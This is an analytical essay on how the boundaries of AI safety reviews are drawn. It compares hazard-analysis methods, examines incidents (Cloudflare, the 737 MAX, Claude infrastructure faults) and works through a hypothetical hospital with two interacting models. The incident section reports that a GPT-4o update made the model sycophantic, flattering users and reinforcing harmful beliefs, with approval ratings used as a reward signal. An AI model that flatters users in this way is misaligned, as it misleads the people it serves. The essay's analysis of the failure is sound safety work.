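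Rismani and colleagues illustrate the value of a system-level view with a physician who misdiagnoses a baby after trusting an imperfect alert too much. An audit of the model alone might find its accuracy acceptable without preventing the misdiagnosis. The example convincingly shows that a boundary should be wider than the model. But the alert and the physician are both inside the clinical-use boundary, so the example does not address how to follow an effect from one boundary to another.

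The diagrams omit some people who could pass on such an effect. The clinical-use diagram leaves out nurses and parents for simplicity, although the team expects them to be involved, and the data-collection diagram leaves out clinicians. In the invented hospital, a diagram without nurses would miss the people whose four-hourly rounds determine how old the readings are. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the method is flexible enough for careless analysts to leave things out, and they recommend that several analysts compare their results. In their own cases, the lead author did each analysis, and the co-authors and outside experts commented on it.

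Inconsistent boundary numbering also makes a hazard harder to follow. The boundary around the running artificial pancreas is number 2 in one passage, number 3 in another and number 1 in the supplement.

The claim is plausible for commands and reports that pass between teams. The cases don't test it for data that pass between separate pipelines, because each concerns a single product. A simple first test would be to follow one hazard from each boundary through the other two diagrams, using the same name for each team or dataset throughout.

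### Dividing the development process into nodes and steps

Qi, Conmy and colleagues, in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, treat the connection between separate analyses as a task in its own right. Their method, HILLS, which they presented at a workshop in 2022, divides a system into three levels:

- the system level, with nodes such as hardware and data transmission
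- the machine-learning lifecycle, with nodes such as data collection and labelling
- the inside of the model, with nodes such as feature extraction

One case study applied hazard analysis to an underwater vehicle that finds a dock by camera and steers into it. The system-level analysis identified misclassification as a possible cause of a crash but could go no further, because no node at that level represents the model's training. The lifecycle-level analysis traced low accuracy to labelling mistakes and missing data. Labelling does not appear in the diagram of how the vehicle works, so a HAZOP team that took its nodes from that diagram would have had no reason to discuss it.

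Qi and colleagues also redefined some guide words. "Less" might mean too little liquid in a chemical plant, but here it means too little data, and "part of" means an incomplete definition or setting.

After analysing the levels separately, they link the causes and hazards across them, first in words and then with an early version of a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of one event depends on others. PHASE leaves this step to the reader. With the links in place, an analyst can also see where a hazard at one level has no cause at the level below.

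For reasons of space, however, the case study covers only perception, the part that locates the dock. None of its 11 nodes represents the route-planning software, so Qi and colleagues can trace how a wrong position leads to an erratic path, but they would miss a planner that steers badly from a correct position.

*The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, divides the same kind of development work into 11 process steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the finished model. Five of the six people behind the method work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving vehicle company that published it on its website, and the sixth works at TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company. Both companies have a commercial interest in having a recognised way to argue that machine learning is safe, and the group recommends using the completed template as evidence for a safety case.

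The template comes with failure modes and remedies filled in. It handles external inputs better than ordinary process FMEA because it doesn't assume they are correct. Its steps for ingesting and validating data cover lost messages, unsynchronised sensor clocks and software updates that change a data format. The template would also cover a laboratory's new blood analyser that labels its results differently.

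The final step is the weak point. Schmitt and colleagues list missing feedback, ignored users and late updates as potential failures, and recommend collecting outcomes and retraining regularly. None of these failures covers label inversion, which can cause retraining to harm the model. The template recommends against continuous learning during use, but periodic retraining leaves the loop in place.

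Schmitt and colleagues leave a proof of concept to future work. Their template is a useful checklist, but its effect on a real project is not yet known.

### Looking beyond the usual boundary

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) deliberately considered hazards beyond the usual STPA boundary and used GPT-4o to keep the work manageable. Their example is a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. They used the model to suggest groups the assistant might affect, including indirectly affected ones such as local businesses and the organisations that maintain the trails, and then to help work out what each group could lose and how.

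The 20 groups had 145 possible losses, which led to 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars, and the researchers merged them into 50 with the model's help. PHASE, by contrast, advises analysts to list no more than ten losses and to start with two to six hazards for each boundary.

The wide search found that the assistant might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions, a hazard that a review of the software alone could easily miss. But Hong and colleagues designed safeguards for only three other hazards of the 50: poor personalisation, the lack of a central monitoring dashboard, and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent. They then narrowed the scope further, analysing in detail only one control action, in which data scientists change the language model or its instructions.

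This is a reasonable way to illustrate a method, and Hong and colleagues present their work as a position paper. It also shows that even when listing hazards takes almost no effort, a wide boundary leaves people with the work of deciding which hazards matter. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis soon became unmanageable. A company that published the list of 50 hazards could appear to have reviewed all of them.

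The total also depends on what counts as a hazard. "The system lacks a dashboard" describes a missing safeguard, and Leveson and Thomas would probably remove it from the list. "The system does not support customisation" is close to the loss it is supposed to cause, a lack of personalisation.

Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, extended their boundary more selectively. They work at the Aerospace Corporation, a US organisation that supports space programmes. Its line managers write weekly reports about their customers, and two language models search the reports for problems that affect several customers at once. One model marks text that sounds negative, and the other compares the marked risks. A person then reviews those that are at least 65% similar between customers.

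Crombie and Byrne followed control outwards to the source of the data, so their analysis included the managers who write the reports. This let them list the hazard that a manager leaves out bad news, which no test of either model would reveal. The office of the corporation's chief engineer, which sponsored the system, can address this hazard by issuing guidance and tracking how many negative items each group reports.

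The system might also contribute to this hazard. If negative reports kept prompting extra questions from senior staff, managers might start to soften their reports, and the models would receive less of the information they were built to find. Tracking the number of negative items could reveal a decline, but it wouldn't show whether managers were softening their reports or the projects had improved.

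The presentation shows two of the system's 13 control structures in detail, but the results cover all 13. Crombie and Byrne found 69 scenarios that lead to unsafe control actions and 86 others in which, for example, a correct instruction is not carried out. (Their breakdown of the 69 adds up to 83, perhaps because some scenarios belong to two groups.) If they had stopped at unsafe control actions, they would have missed more than half of the scenarios.

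The analysis of the second system, which looks for faint objects in infrared images, used a different boundary. Because the system was only a concept, the analysis focused on technical faults in its architecture and less on how people would develop it. A later review would need to add the development process, since decisions about training data would by then have shaped the model.

### Dividing a flight and an examination

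Some AI systems consist of a single trained model with no internal parts that analysts can usefully separate. *RL-STPA* instead divides a simulated delivery drone's mission by time into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. It trains the model on the whole mission but tests each phase separately, and it reports results for obstacle avoidance.

| Wind speed | Flights that succeeded |
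|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

These tests revealed a weakness that an average over whole missions in calm weather could have hidden. The researchers could then limit the drone to light winds or train it in stronger ones. They chose more training and left its results to a later paper.

The study's conclusion that the drone is safe in winds up to 4.5 metres per second is too generous. A 95% success rate means one flight in 20 failed. If the figure comes from 20 flights, like the others the study describes in detail, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 0.1% to 25%. The study also defines coming within 25 centimetres of an obstacle as a hazard, and the drone did so even with one tree and no wind.

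Dividing the mission by time also creates boundaries within it. Each test of obstacle avoidance starts the drone at a fixed distance from the tree. On a real mission, the drone would arrive from the previous phase, perhaps too fast or blown off course. Separate tests preserve what the model has learned, as the researchers argue, but they don't necessarily reproduce the situations in which it has to use that learning. Comparing the failure rate in isolated tests with the rate at the same point in complete missions would show how much this matters.

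In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) began their hazard analysis with a procedure in which people and a machine take turns. Their prototype, MammoBot, has two robotic arms that hold up patients who are too weak to stay in position for a breast X-ray, which staff can't do because of the radiation. Clinicians, engineers and patient representatives worked out the steps of the examination together, so the people who would be in the room helped decide what the analysis included.

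The team then applied two methods to the same workflow. It used SHARD, a relative of HAZOP for computer systems, to find technical and procedural deviations, and STPA to find unsafe actions in the interaction with users. Many of the hazards came from mistimed actions or from people misreading what the system was doing, rather than from broken components. For example, the robot might start moving a patient to the next position before she is ready. If the team had analysed only the arms, it would have treated that movement as correct.

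The methods probably contributed to this finding, since two of SHARD's five guide words are "early" and "late". The share of timing hazards therefore reflects what the analysts looked for as well as how the robot behaves.

### No independent list of hazards

The case studies show that analysts can find hazards outside a model, often ones that would be hard to find by examining the model alone, but not what share of the hazards the analysts found. A team that lists 22 unsafe control actions can't tell from the list whether the system has 25 or 200, and without knowing the total, no one can tell whether the analysis was thorough.

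Hazard totals aren't comparable between studies because the analysts counted different things at different levels of detail. Hong and colleagues reduced their count from 1,159 hazards to 50 without changing the product.

Rismani and colleagues checked their hazards against the literature and the views of specialists. This is a good way to catch entries that make no sense, but it is less effective at finding omissions, because the specialists saw a list that someone else had already organised, and some of them had helped supply the information behind it.

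Operating experience could provide an independent list of hazards, but several of these systems had little or none. The sepsis model was in shadow mode, the insulin algorithm was a research project, the mammography robot was a prototype, and the drone flew only in simulation. The drone simulation comes closest to an independent check because the drone can hit a tree whether or not an analyst expected it to, but it can fail only in conditions that somebody chose to simulate.

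For text-to-image models, researchers could use existing sources to compile the ranked list of harms that the comparisons of methods lacked. Rismani and colleagues cite a review that covers at least 170 articles on the social harms of algorithms. One group could compile the list from such sources, and a second group could analyse the product without seeing the list. Comparing the two would show how many of the listed harms the analysis missed, but it would cover only harms that somebody had already described. The people who compile the list should not also choose the boundary of the analysis, because they would probably leave the same things out of both.

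## Incidents whose causes lay outside the reviewed part

Incident reports start from something that went wrong, so they can reveal causes that no analyst thought to list. This section covers an internet outage, two air crashes, a chatbot update and several weeks of degraded answers from a language model. In each case, the checks covered one part of the system, and an important cause lay in another part or in the connection between the two.

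### A file that the company made itself

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, passing on requests and blocking attacks. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program instead of a person, and customers can use the score to block bots. The model depends on a feature file, which lists the traits it uses. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine on the network so that the model keeps up with new kinds of bots.

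On 18 November 2025, the feature file stopped much of the network's traffic. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day (all times are UTC):

1. At 11:05, engineers changed the permissions on a database to make queries safer and more reliable. Users could now see details of some underlying tables as well as the main ones.
2. The query behind the feature file asked for the columns of a table without specifying which database it meant. It had always returned one set of columns, but now it also returned duplicates from the underlying tables.
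3. The software that read the file could handle at most 200 features. The model used about 60, so the limit seemed generous, but the new file exceeded it.
4. The newer version of the traffic-handling software did not handle this error and crashed. Visitors to customers' websites began to see error pages at about 11:28.
5. Engineers stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had an older one in place by 14:30, when most traffic recovered. All services were working again at 17:06.

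Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled, or more than doubled, but the number of features must have more than tripled to go from 60 to over 200.

The cause was a database permissions change, which the bot-detection team could not have found in its own code. The change reached the database machines gradually, so for a while each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept failing and recovering. The engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, coincidentally went down too.

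The older version of the traffic-handling software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots turned away large numbers of real visitors. A similar fault in the invented hospital's sepsis pipeline could be more dangerous than a crash. Nurses who saw an error message would know to check the patients themselves, but they would have no such warning if the pipeline gave everyone a low score.

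The software checked the number of features but had no safe response to a file that failed the check. Cloudflare also acknowledges an old assumption that the query would return columns from only one database. The engineers who changed the permissions could have tested this interface assumption if they had known that the bot model relied on it.

Cloudflare plans to check configuration files that it generates itself as strictly as it checks user input. This reverses the process FMEA convention of assuming that incoming material is correct. A reviewer following the new rule would have had to ask what happens when a file is too large, and might have suggested keeping the last good one. But the reviewer might also have seen no reason to worry, because the limit was 200 and current use was 60.

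The outage may have changed other companies' systems as well. Krebs on Security (2025), a news site about computer crime, published questions for customers who had routed their traffic around Cloudflare, including who had approved the emergency changes and whether temporary workarounds had become permanent. A safety review from before the outage might no longer describe such a customer's system.

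### An old sensor and a new function

At Cloudflare, a change to one part disabled another part that nobody had changed. On the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, a new function depended on an old sensor.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX from an earlier version of the 737 and added MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS used readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. According to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*, investigators suspected that MCAS had pushed the noses down because of readings from a single faulty sensor. The FAA's later review lists reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor as its first safety issue (FAA, 2022).

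The FAA asked a team from its own staff, nine other aviation authorities and NASA to examine how it had approved the 737 MAX's flight controls. The team's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), identifies a gap in the boundary rule. For an aircraft based on an earlier design, the rule covered each change and the "areas affected by the change". The angle-of-attack sensors affected MCAS, but they fell outside the rule because Boeing had not changed them and MCAS did not affect them.

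Members of the team recommended extending the rule to "areas affecting a change". In the hospital, a new version of the sepsis model would then prompt a review of the vital signs it receives, even if nurses still take them the same way.

The team also criticised the piecemeal assessment. Boeing had presented each change separately, and nobody had assessed the safety of MCAS as a complete function. The description of MCAS was spread over several documents, some of them revised from the previous aircraft's. During flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds but did not update the safety assessment, because it considered high speed the critical case. The assessment covered the software requirements only up to Revision C, but the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

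Boeing analysed only the worst combination of angle-of-attack sensor failures, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives false readings. Its analysts already considered this catastrophic, so they did not revisit it after Boeing added MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that this was not enough to identify the dangers of a single sensor failing. Analysts elsewhere could easily repeat this shortcut. STPA also tells them to assume the worst case, but they should still examine milder faults, which may be more common and may have new consequences after a change.

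Boeing's analysis also relied on assumptions about the pilots. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so a pilot who responded to a malfunction within four seconds, as Boeing expected, would limit the movement to just over one degree. Boeing also assumed that the crew would correct the stabiliser after each false activation, so several activations would be no worse than one. The team found no studies supporting the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure, and preliminary information from both crashes suggested that the crews had not responded as assumed.

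According to the review, Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rules in treating the MAX as a version of an older aircraft. Following a boundary rule therefore doesn't show that the boundary is adequate. Besides the narrow rule, the team found that the FAA had too few experienced engineers, and it saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf.

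### Changes that looked good one at a time

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic. Its answers flattered users and could also reinforce doubts, fuel anger or encourage impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollout finished on 25 April, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

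OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how its engineers test many small training changes separately, combine them into one model, and evaluate that model before launch. The April changes included better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had "looked beneficial individually", but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy.

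One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. During training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably made the model more sycophantic.

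OpenAI gives no figures, but a hypothetical example shows how separate tests can miss such an effect. Suppose the main reward signal scores an honest answer 3 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces this lead by 1.2 points. Any one change leaves the honest answer 1.8 points ahead, but all three together put it 0.6 points behind, and training starts to favour flattery.

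The combined model went through several kinds of tests before launch:

- **Test questions.** These covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good.
- **Safety tests.** These mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, along with answers on sensitive subjects such as suicide and health.
- **Expert use.** Some of the staff who tried the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy.
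- **A/B tests.** A small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems. It launched the model because of positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

A rule requiring OpenAI to test the changes together would therefore not have been enough, because OpenAI did so. A bigger weakness was that the A/B tests used measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also become a reward signal in training. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. Users' preference for answers that agree with them could therefore distort both training and test results.

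A better rule would require at least one launch test whose measure is not derived from a training signal. For example, specialists could judge whether the model corrects a user who confidently describes a dangerous plan. Starting the analysis from losses, as STPA does, could also have led to such a test. One such loss is a user acting on a harmful belief that the chatbot has reinforced, which neither coding questions nor approval ratings would reveal.

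The period considered was also too short. In a passage reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that it relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A rating of one answer may miss harm that comes from many agreeable answers in a row.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to treating behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch. But it can still be hard to confine a reward signal's effects to the part of a product it was meant for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a largely harmless example, in which a signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accidentally rewarded metaphors about goblins and other creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5% of responses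 but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and the habit spread to other modes during training.

OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality in March 2026 and removed the signal, but its next model, GPT-5.5, had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, although OpenAI never released it with that personality. A review limited to the personality would have missed the effects on other modes and on GPT-5.5.

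### The servers between a model and its users

A company can also test a model properly and then run it on faulty equipment. This happened to Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the servers and software that run the models:

| Fault | Period | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some short requests went to servers set up for very long texts | From 5 August, with the last fixes in place by 18 September | Worse answers for 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour |
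| Engineers installed a faulty server configuration | 25 August to 2 September | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
| New code exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions | From late August, with rollbacks on 4 and 12 September | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next word |

The first fault shows how two changes can combine. It affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spreads requests across its servers sent many more to the wrong servers. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

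Anthropic's checks before a release included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial with a small group. These missed the problems that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The first fault would also have been hard to detect because it affected a small share of requests. Suppose the model normally answers 80% of a 1,000-question test correctly, and 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong servers. Even if all eight of those answers were wrong, the score would fall only to about 79.4%, and chance alone can easily move it by a percentage point. If the test ran on separate servers, the fault would not affect the score.

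The history of the compiler fault began in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable next word and added a workaround. In August 2025, they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. But it had also been protecting against a second fault that nobody knew about, in a fast method of finding the most probable words.

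One possible rule is that engineers should test everything behind a safeguard before removing it, including parts they haven't changed. This would have led them to test the fast method, but they might still have missed the fault, because it appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were switched on.

For the other two faults, the review needed to follow a request from the user through the servers to the finished answer on each type of hardware. Anthropic said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users. Its privacy rules protect users by restricting engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported, but this made the faults harder to trace, so Anthropic also wants better tools for investigating complaints.

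Testing the servers still leaves out the software that people use to reach the model. In spring 2026, users of the programming tool Claude Code complained about declining quality. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* attributes this to three independent changes to Claude Code and related products, and reports that direct access to the models was unaffected. One change lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another was supposed to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful (Willison, 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

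The third change was an instruction to write less, which harmed coding quality when combined with other instructions. Anthropic reports that neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Each change affected different users at different times, which made the overall decline look random.

Test environments have boundaries too, and some model tests in 2026 assumed an isolation from outside systems that did not exist.

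### What incident reports leave out

These reports make the path from cause to harm look more obvious than it was before the outage. To connect the database permission to the bot model in advance, the engineers would have had to consider every query that the new permissions could affect, and the one that generated the feature file might have been one of very many.

Warnings are also easier to recognise afterwards. OpenAI writes that its testers' unease was "hinting at something important", but it doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If, for example, they had doubts about eight of 20 updates and only one of the eight was harmful, acting on every doubt would have delayed seven good updates. Members of the 737 MAX team may be right that more FAA involvement would probably have improved the design of MCAS, but they formed that view after two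 crashes.

The companies also decide what to publish. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share this much technical detail about its infrastructure. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Willison (2025) recalls criticising OpenAI's first statement as "relatively thin" and welcomes the longer one that followed. Without the second statement, outsiders would know much less about the tests OpenAI had run.

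Published incidents are probably more noticeable than typical ones. Users complain about error pages or Thai characters in an English answer, but may not notice a risk score that is plausible but wrong. Even detailed reports can omit what a reviewer most needs to know. Cloudflare explains its failure thoroughly but does not describe whether or how anyone reviewed the permissions change beforehand, which matters because a narrow review and a missing one would need different remedies.

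Records from the time of an incident make later accounts easier to check. For example, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of dated status updates, shows that the company had linked Claude Opus 3 to the problem by 12 September, five days before it published its full account. Independent investigators can go further, but export controls and confidentiality rules for accident investigations limited what the 737 MAX team could examine.

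Finally, nobody has counted the narrowly reviewed changes that caused no incident. The letter accompanying the 737 MAX review gives a five-year average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. AI companies publish no comparable rate for retrained models, new reward signals or server changes. Suppose they had four serious incidents of this kind in a year. If they had made 400 changes with similarly narrow reviews, 1% would have gone wrong, which could justify wider reviews for all of them. With 400,000 changes, the rate would be 0.001%, and simple checks at the interfaces might be a better use of the same effort.

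For each change, companies could start recording which parts the review covered, which it left out, and whether a later fault came from one of the omitted parts.

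## A worked example with two hospital pipelines

Suppose the hospital asks its sepsis and bed-allocation teams to review their pipelines together. The hospital and its staff, figures and decisions are hypothetical, so the review illustrates a procedure but is not evidence that the procedure works.

The teams start from two losses. The first is death or organ damage from delayed sepsis treatment. The second is serious harm from unsafe bed placement, where a patient with any illness is put in a bed with too little monitoring. The teams exclude financial losses, such as those from wrong bills, and record this exclusion.

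### Drawing the graph

The teams draw a directed graph in which an arrow from A to B means that a change in A can alter B. The graph has to include people, because the sepsis model changes the patient records mainly through what clinicians do. Some effects occur within hours, while others occur only when a team retrains its model.

| Element | What it passes on within hours | What it passes on only at retraining |
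|---|---|---|
| Laboratory feed | Test results to the record store | Nothing |
| Ward monitoring | Vital signs to the record store, bedside alarms to clinicians | Nothing |
| Record store | Recent values to feature calculation, discharge codes to the billing report | Past records to retraining |
| Feature calculation | Input variables to both models | Nothing |
| Sepsis model | Alerts to clinicians | Nothing |
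| Bed-allocation model | Recommendations to bed managers | Nothing |
| Clinicians | Test orders to the laboratory, treatments and diagnoses to the record store, requests for monitored beds to bed managers | Nothing |
| Bed managers | Patients to a ward, which determines how often ward monitoring measures them | Nothing |
| Retraining | Nothing | New versions to both models |
| Billing report | Nothing | Nothing |

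The graph has 16 arrows and does not show how either model calculates its scores. Axelsson (2020), in *Towards a Unified Approach to System-of-Systems Risk Analysis Based on Systems Theory*, advises analysts of linked systems to treat each system as a black box as far as possible. Existing systems often come with plenty of documentation, and analysts who read all of it can run out of time to study the links between systems.

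### Finding the groups

To find out which elements influence one another, the teams start at the sepsis model and follow the arrows forward. Alerts reach clinicians, whose orders and notes reach the record store, and from there the arrows lead to everything else in the table. The teams then follow the arrows backward from the sepsis model and reach every element except the billing report. The nine elements that appear in both searches form a strongly connected component, a group in which every member can influence every other. The billing report forms its own component because no arrow leaves it.

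The teams repeat the search using only the arrows whose effects occur within hours. Retraining drops out, but the other eight elements still form one group. The two pipelines would therefore affect each other through blood tests and bed placements even if nobody retrained a model.

Before accepting a group, the teams should check that it doesn't result from a graph with too little detail. In this hospital, the loop is real because the bed-allocation model uses readings taken after arrival. If the model used only details that staff record on arrival, such as age and past illnesses, no alert could affect its recommendation within hours. The graph would still put the model in the group, because all records pass through one element called "record store". Splitting that element into arrival details and later readings would correct this.

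The teams decide to review the group of eight together, because separating the pipelines would require withholding current readings from one of the models, which would make that model more dangerous. Mount Sinai points to another reason for a joint review. If staff act on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changes and the other model's prediction is out of date. Fresh data would solve this, but collecting them can be costly or impractical. In a joint review, the teams can at least check whether the bed-allocation model recalculates after a patient has received fluids and antibiotics. If they reviewed the pipelines separately, each team might assume that the other had checked this.

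Retraining works over months, so the teams can either include it in the joint review and try to predict how each version will alter the records used to train the next, or cut the arrow from the record store to retraining. Cutting the arrow requires a barrier that stops each version from affecting the next through those records.

### A frozen dataset

One possible barrier is a frozen dataset, a dated copy of old records that nobody adds to. The sepsis team can't create this barrier alone, because if the bed-allocation team keeps training on current records, the alerts can still affect bed placement and, through it, the sepsis model's readings.

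The copy also has to be older than both models. In one simulation, Vaid and colleagues built a mortality model from records that a kidney injury model had already influenced. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When one in 20 of the kidney model's correct warnings prevented the injury, 18 of the deaths disappeared from the records, rising to 185 when half of the warnings did. A sepsis team could have the same problem if it used records from before its own alerts but after the bed-allocation model's launch.

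The drawback of freezing is that a model that retrains on the same records stays much the same while patients and treatments change. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a review of how to evaluate AI in healthcare, cites a study that followed four models over two and a half years and found a gradual decline in performance, most noticeable at one year. Definitions also change, and *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* gives the example of sepsis. In 2016, international guidelines replaced a definition based on signs of inflammation with one based on failing organs, and models that had learned the old definition performed erratically against the new one.

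AUROC, the usual measure of accuracy, may not reveal this ageing, because a model can rank patients well and still get the number of beds wrong. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, the model that was never retrained had a slightly higher AUROC over the six simulated years than on its training data, but its average daily bed error rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Part of the increase probably comes from comparing training data with new data, but even half of the 7.42-bed error would be noticeable in a hospital with 12 monitored beds.

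The two teams therefore agree to freeze the training data for 12 months and to check the ranking of patients and the predicted totals every month. The freeze gives them time, but they still have to decide what to train on afterwards.

### Records that show a model's influence

From now on, the record store could log each bed recommendation, the bed managers' decision and the versions of both models, as well as the alerts and the staff's responses.

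This may not be a sufficient barrier, even though it lets a team remove the patients whom a model had influenced and retrain on the rest. Vaid and colleagues tested that remedy and another, which kept those patients but gave the model an extra input that marked them. When a model retrained on records it had influenced itself, the remedies mostly restored one measure of accuracy but not the lost specificity. For the mortality model that followed the kidney model, they helped to varying degrees when staff seldom acted on warnings, and made no noticeable difference when staff often did.

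A small calculation shows why removing patients can fail. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without treatment. The model alerts staff to 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, and staff act on every alert. If the team removes all 200 from the training data, 800 patients remain, of whom 20 develop sepsis. The sepsis rate falls from 10% to 2.5%, and the remaining cases are the ones the old model missed.

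*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) argues that patients who received a high score but no treatment are not a sufficient comparison group for showing what happens without treatment, even when the hospital records every intervention. One likely reason is that doctors tend to leave a patient untreated because something they noticed at the bedside reassured them, and the data may not include it.

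The diagnosis also needs to be independent of the alert, since doctors may record sepsis because an alert suggested it. *Medical machine learning operations*, a paper on AI in radiology, warns that models trained on labels from other models can deteriorate. A doctor who hasn't seen the scores could check a random sample of diagnoses.

The teams decide to log the models' influence but don't count the log as a barrier. It will help them notice when the records have changed, and they will need it for any later statistical correction.

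### A comparison group

A comparison group would supply recent records that the alerts haven't influenced. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) examine this option in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. For some patients, the hospital either calculates no risk scores or doesn't show the scores to doctors. These patients can still have any treatment, and their doctors assess them as they would have before the model existed. The team retrains the model only on these patients' records.

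The ethical difficulty is that a doctor who could see a useful score should normally use it. Chislett and colleagues reply that if every doctor does, the next version of the model will be less accurate for everyone. They compare three ways of choosing the group:

- **Random patients.** This gives the most representative data. In the hospital, however, two patients with the same symptoms could lie in neighbouring beds, and only one of them would have an alert.
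- **Random wards or hospitals.** Everyone in the same place gets the same care, but care then differs between places, and a few wards may not represent the rest.
- **Volunteers.** Patients keep more control over their care, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so the next model may be worse for people who seldom volunteer.

Chislett and colleagues add that using a comparison group may be unjustifiable, even if patients consent, when those in the group could come to direct harm. Sepsis alerts seem to be such a case. If the hospital has good evidence that the alerts save lives, it can't reasonably switch them off for every tenth patient to improve next year's model.

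*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* describes a comparison group as more acceptable when the harm to each person in it is low. The hospital could withhold scores only from patients clearly at low risk, but their records would provide little information about the patients it is most important for the model to recognise.

The hospital can partly avoid this problem if it hasn't finished installing the alerts. Suppose only the medical wards have them, and training staff on the surgical wards will take six months. The hospital can train the surgical wards in random order and keep the records of those still waiting. No patient loses an alert that their ward could already have used. The records wouldn't represent the medical wards. They would also be free only of the sepsis model's direct influence, because bed managers on the surgical wards already follow the bed-allocation model.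 The bed-allocation team would have to keep its model unchanged during those months, which the freeze already requires.

The hospital's ethics committee approves this plan. Freezing the training data removes the arrow from the record store to retraining, so retraining becomes an input to the group instead of a member. The teams still have to review every new version before its release, but until the freeze ends they don't have to predict how it will alter the training data for the next one.

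### Looking for causes

The joint review now looks for causes of the two losses. Redmond (2007) classified the hazards of linked systems, and Axelsson summarises the types. Hazards that come from one system alone remain the responsibility of the organisation that owns it, so a programming error in the sepsis model stays with the sepsis team. The other types arise from the links, and the teams use each of them as a prompt:

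- **Defined interfaces.** What if something goes wrong on an arrow in the graph? The bedside equipment's network connection could fail, so the store keeps showing old vital signs.
- **Other paths.** What could pass between elements without using an arrow? Doctors who come to trust the alerts might examine patients without alerts less often.
- **Shared resources.** What do both pipelines need that could run short? Both add to the work of the same ward nurses.
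- **Misread information.** What could the receiver understand differently from the sender? When data are missing, the sepsis pipeline shows a blank instead of a score, and a bed manager could take the blank to mean low risk.

Redmond also has a type for changes between arrangements. Suppose the monitored unit closes for a day's cleaning and its patients move to the general ward. If the store still lists them under the old unit, the sepsis pipeline runs as if new readings will arrive every few minutes and doesn't request any.

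Some causes fit more than one type. The blank score, for example, also travels along a defined interface. The overlap does no harm, because the types are there to prompt questions and nobody needs to count the answers by type.

Each cause then gets one owner, the person who can change it at its source. This rule matters most for causes that several people contribute to. "Patients at risk are on the general ward with old readings" has no single owner, so the teams divide it into a wrong recommendation, a full unit and too few nurses. The hospital also appoints a data manager to own the record store, feature calculation and training data, because otherwise each team could expect the other to look after them.

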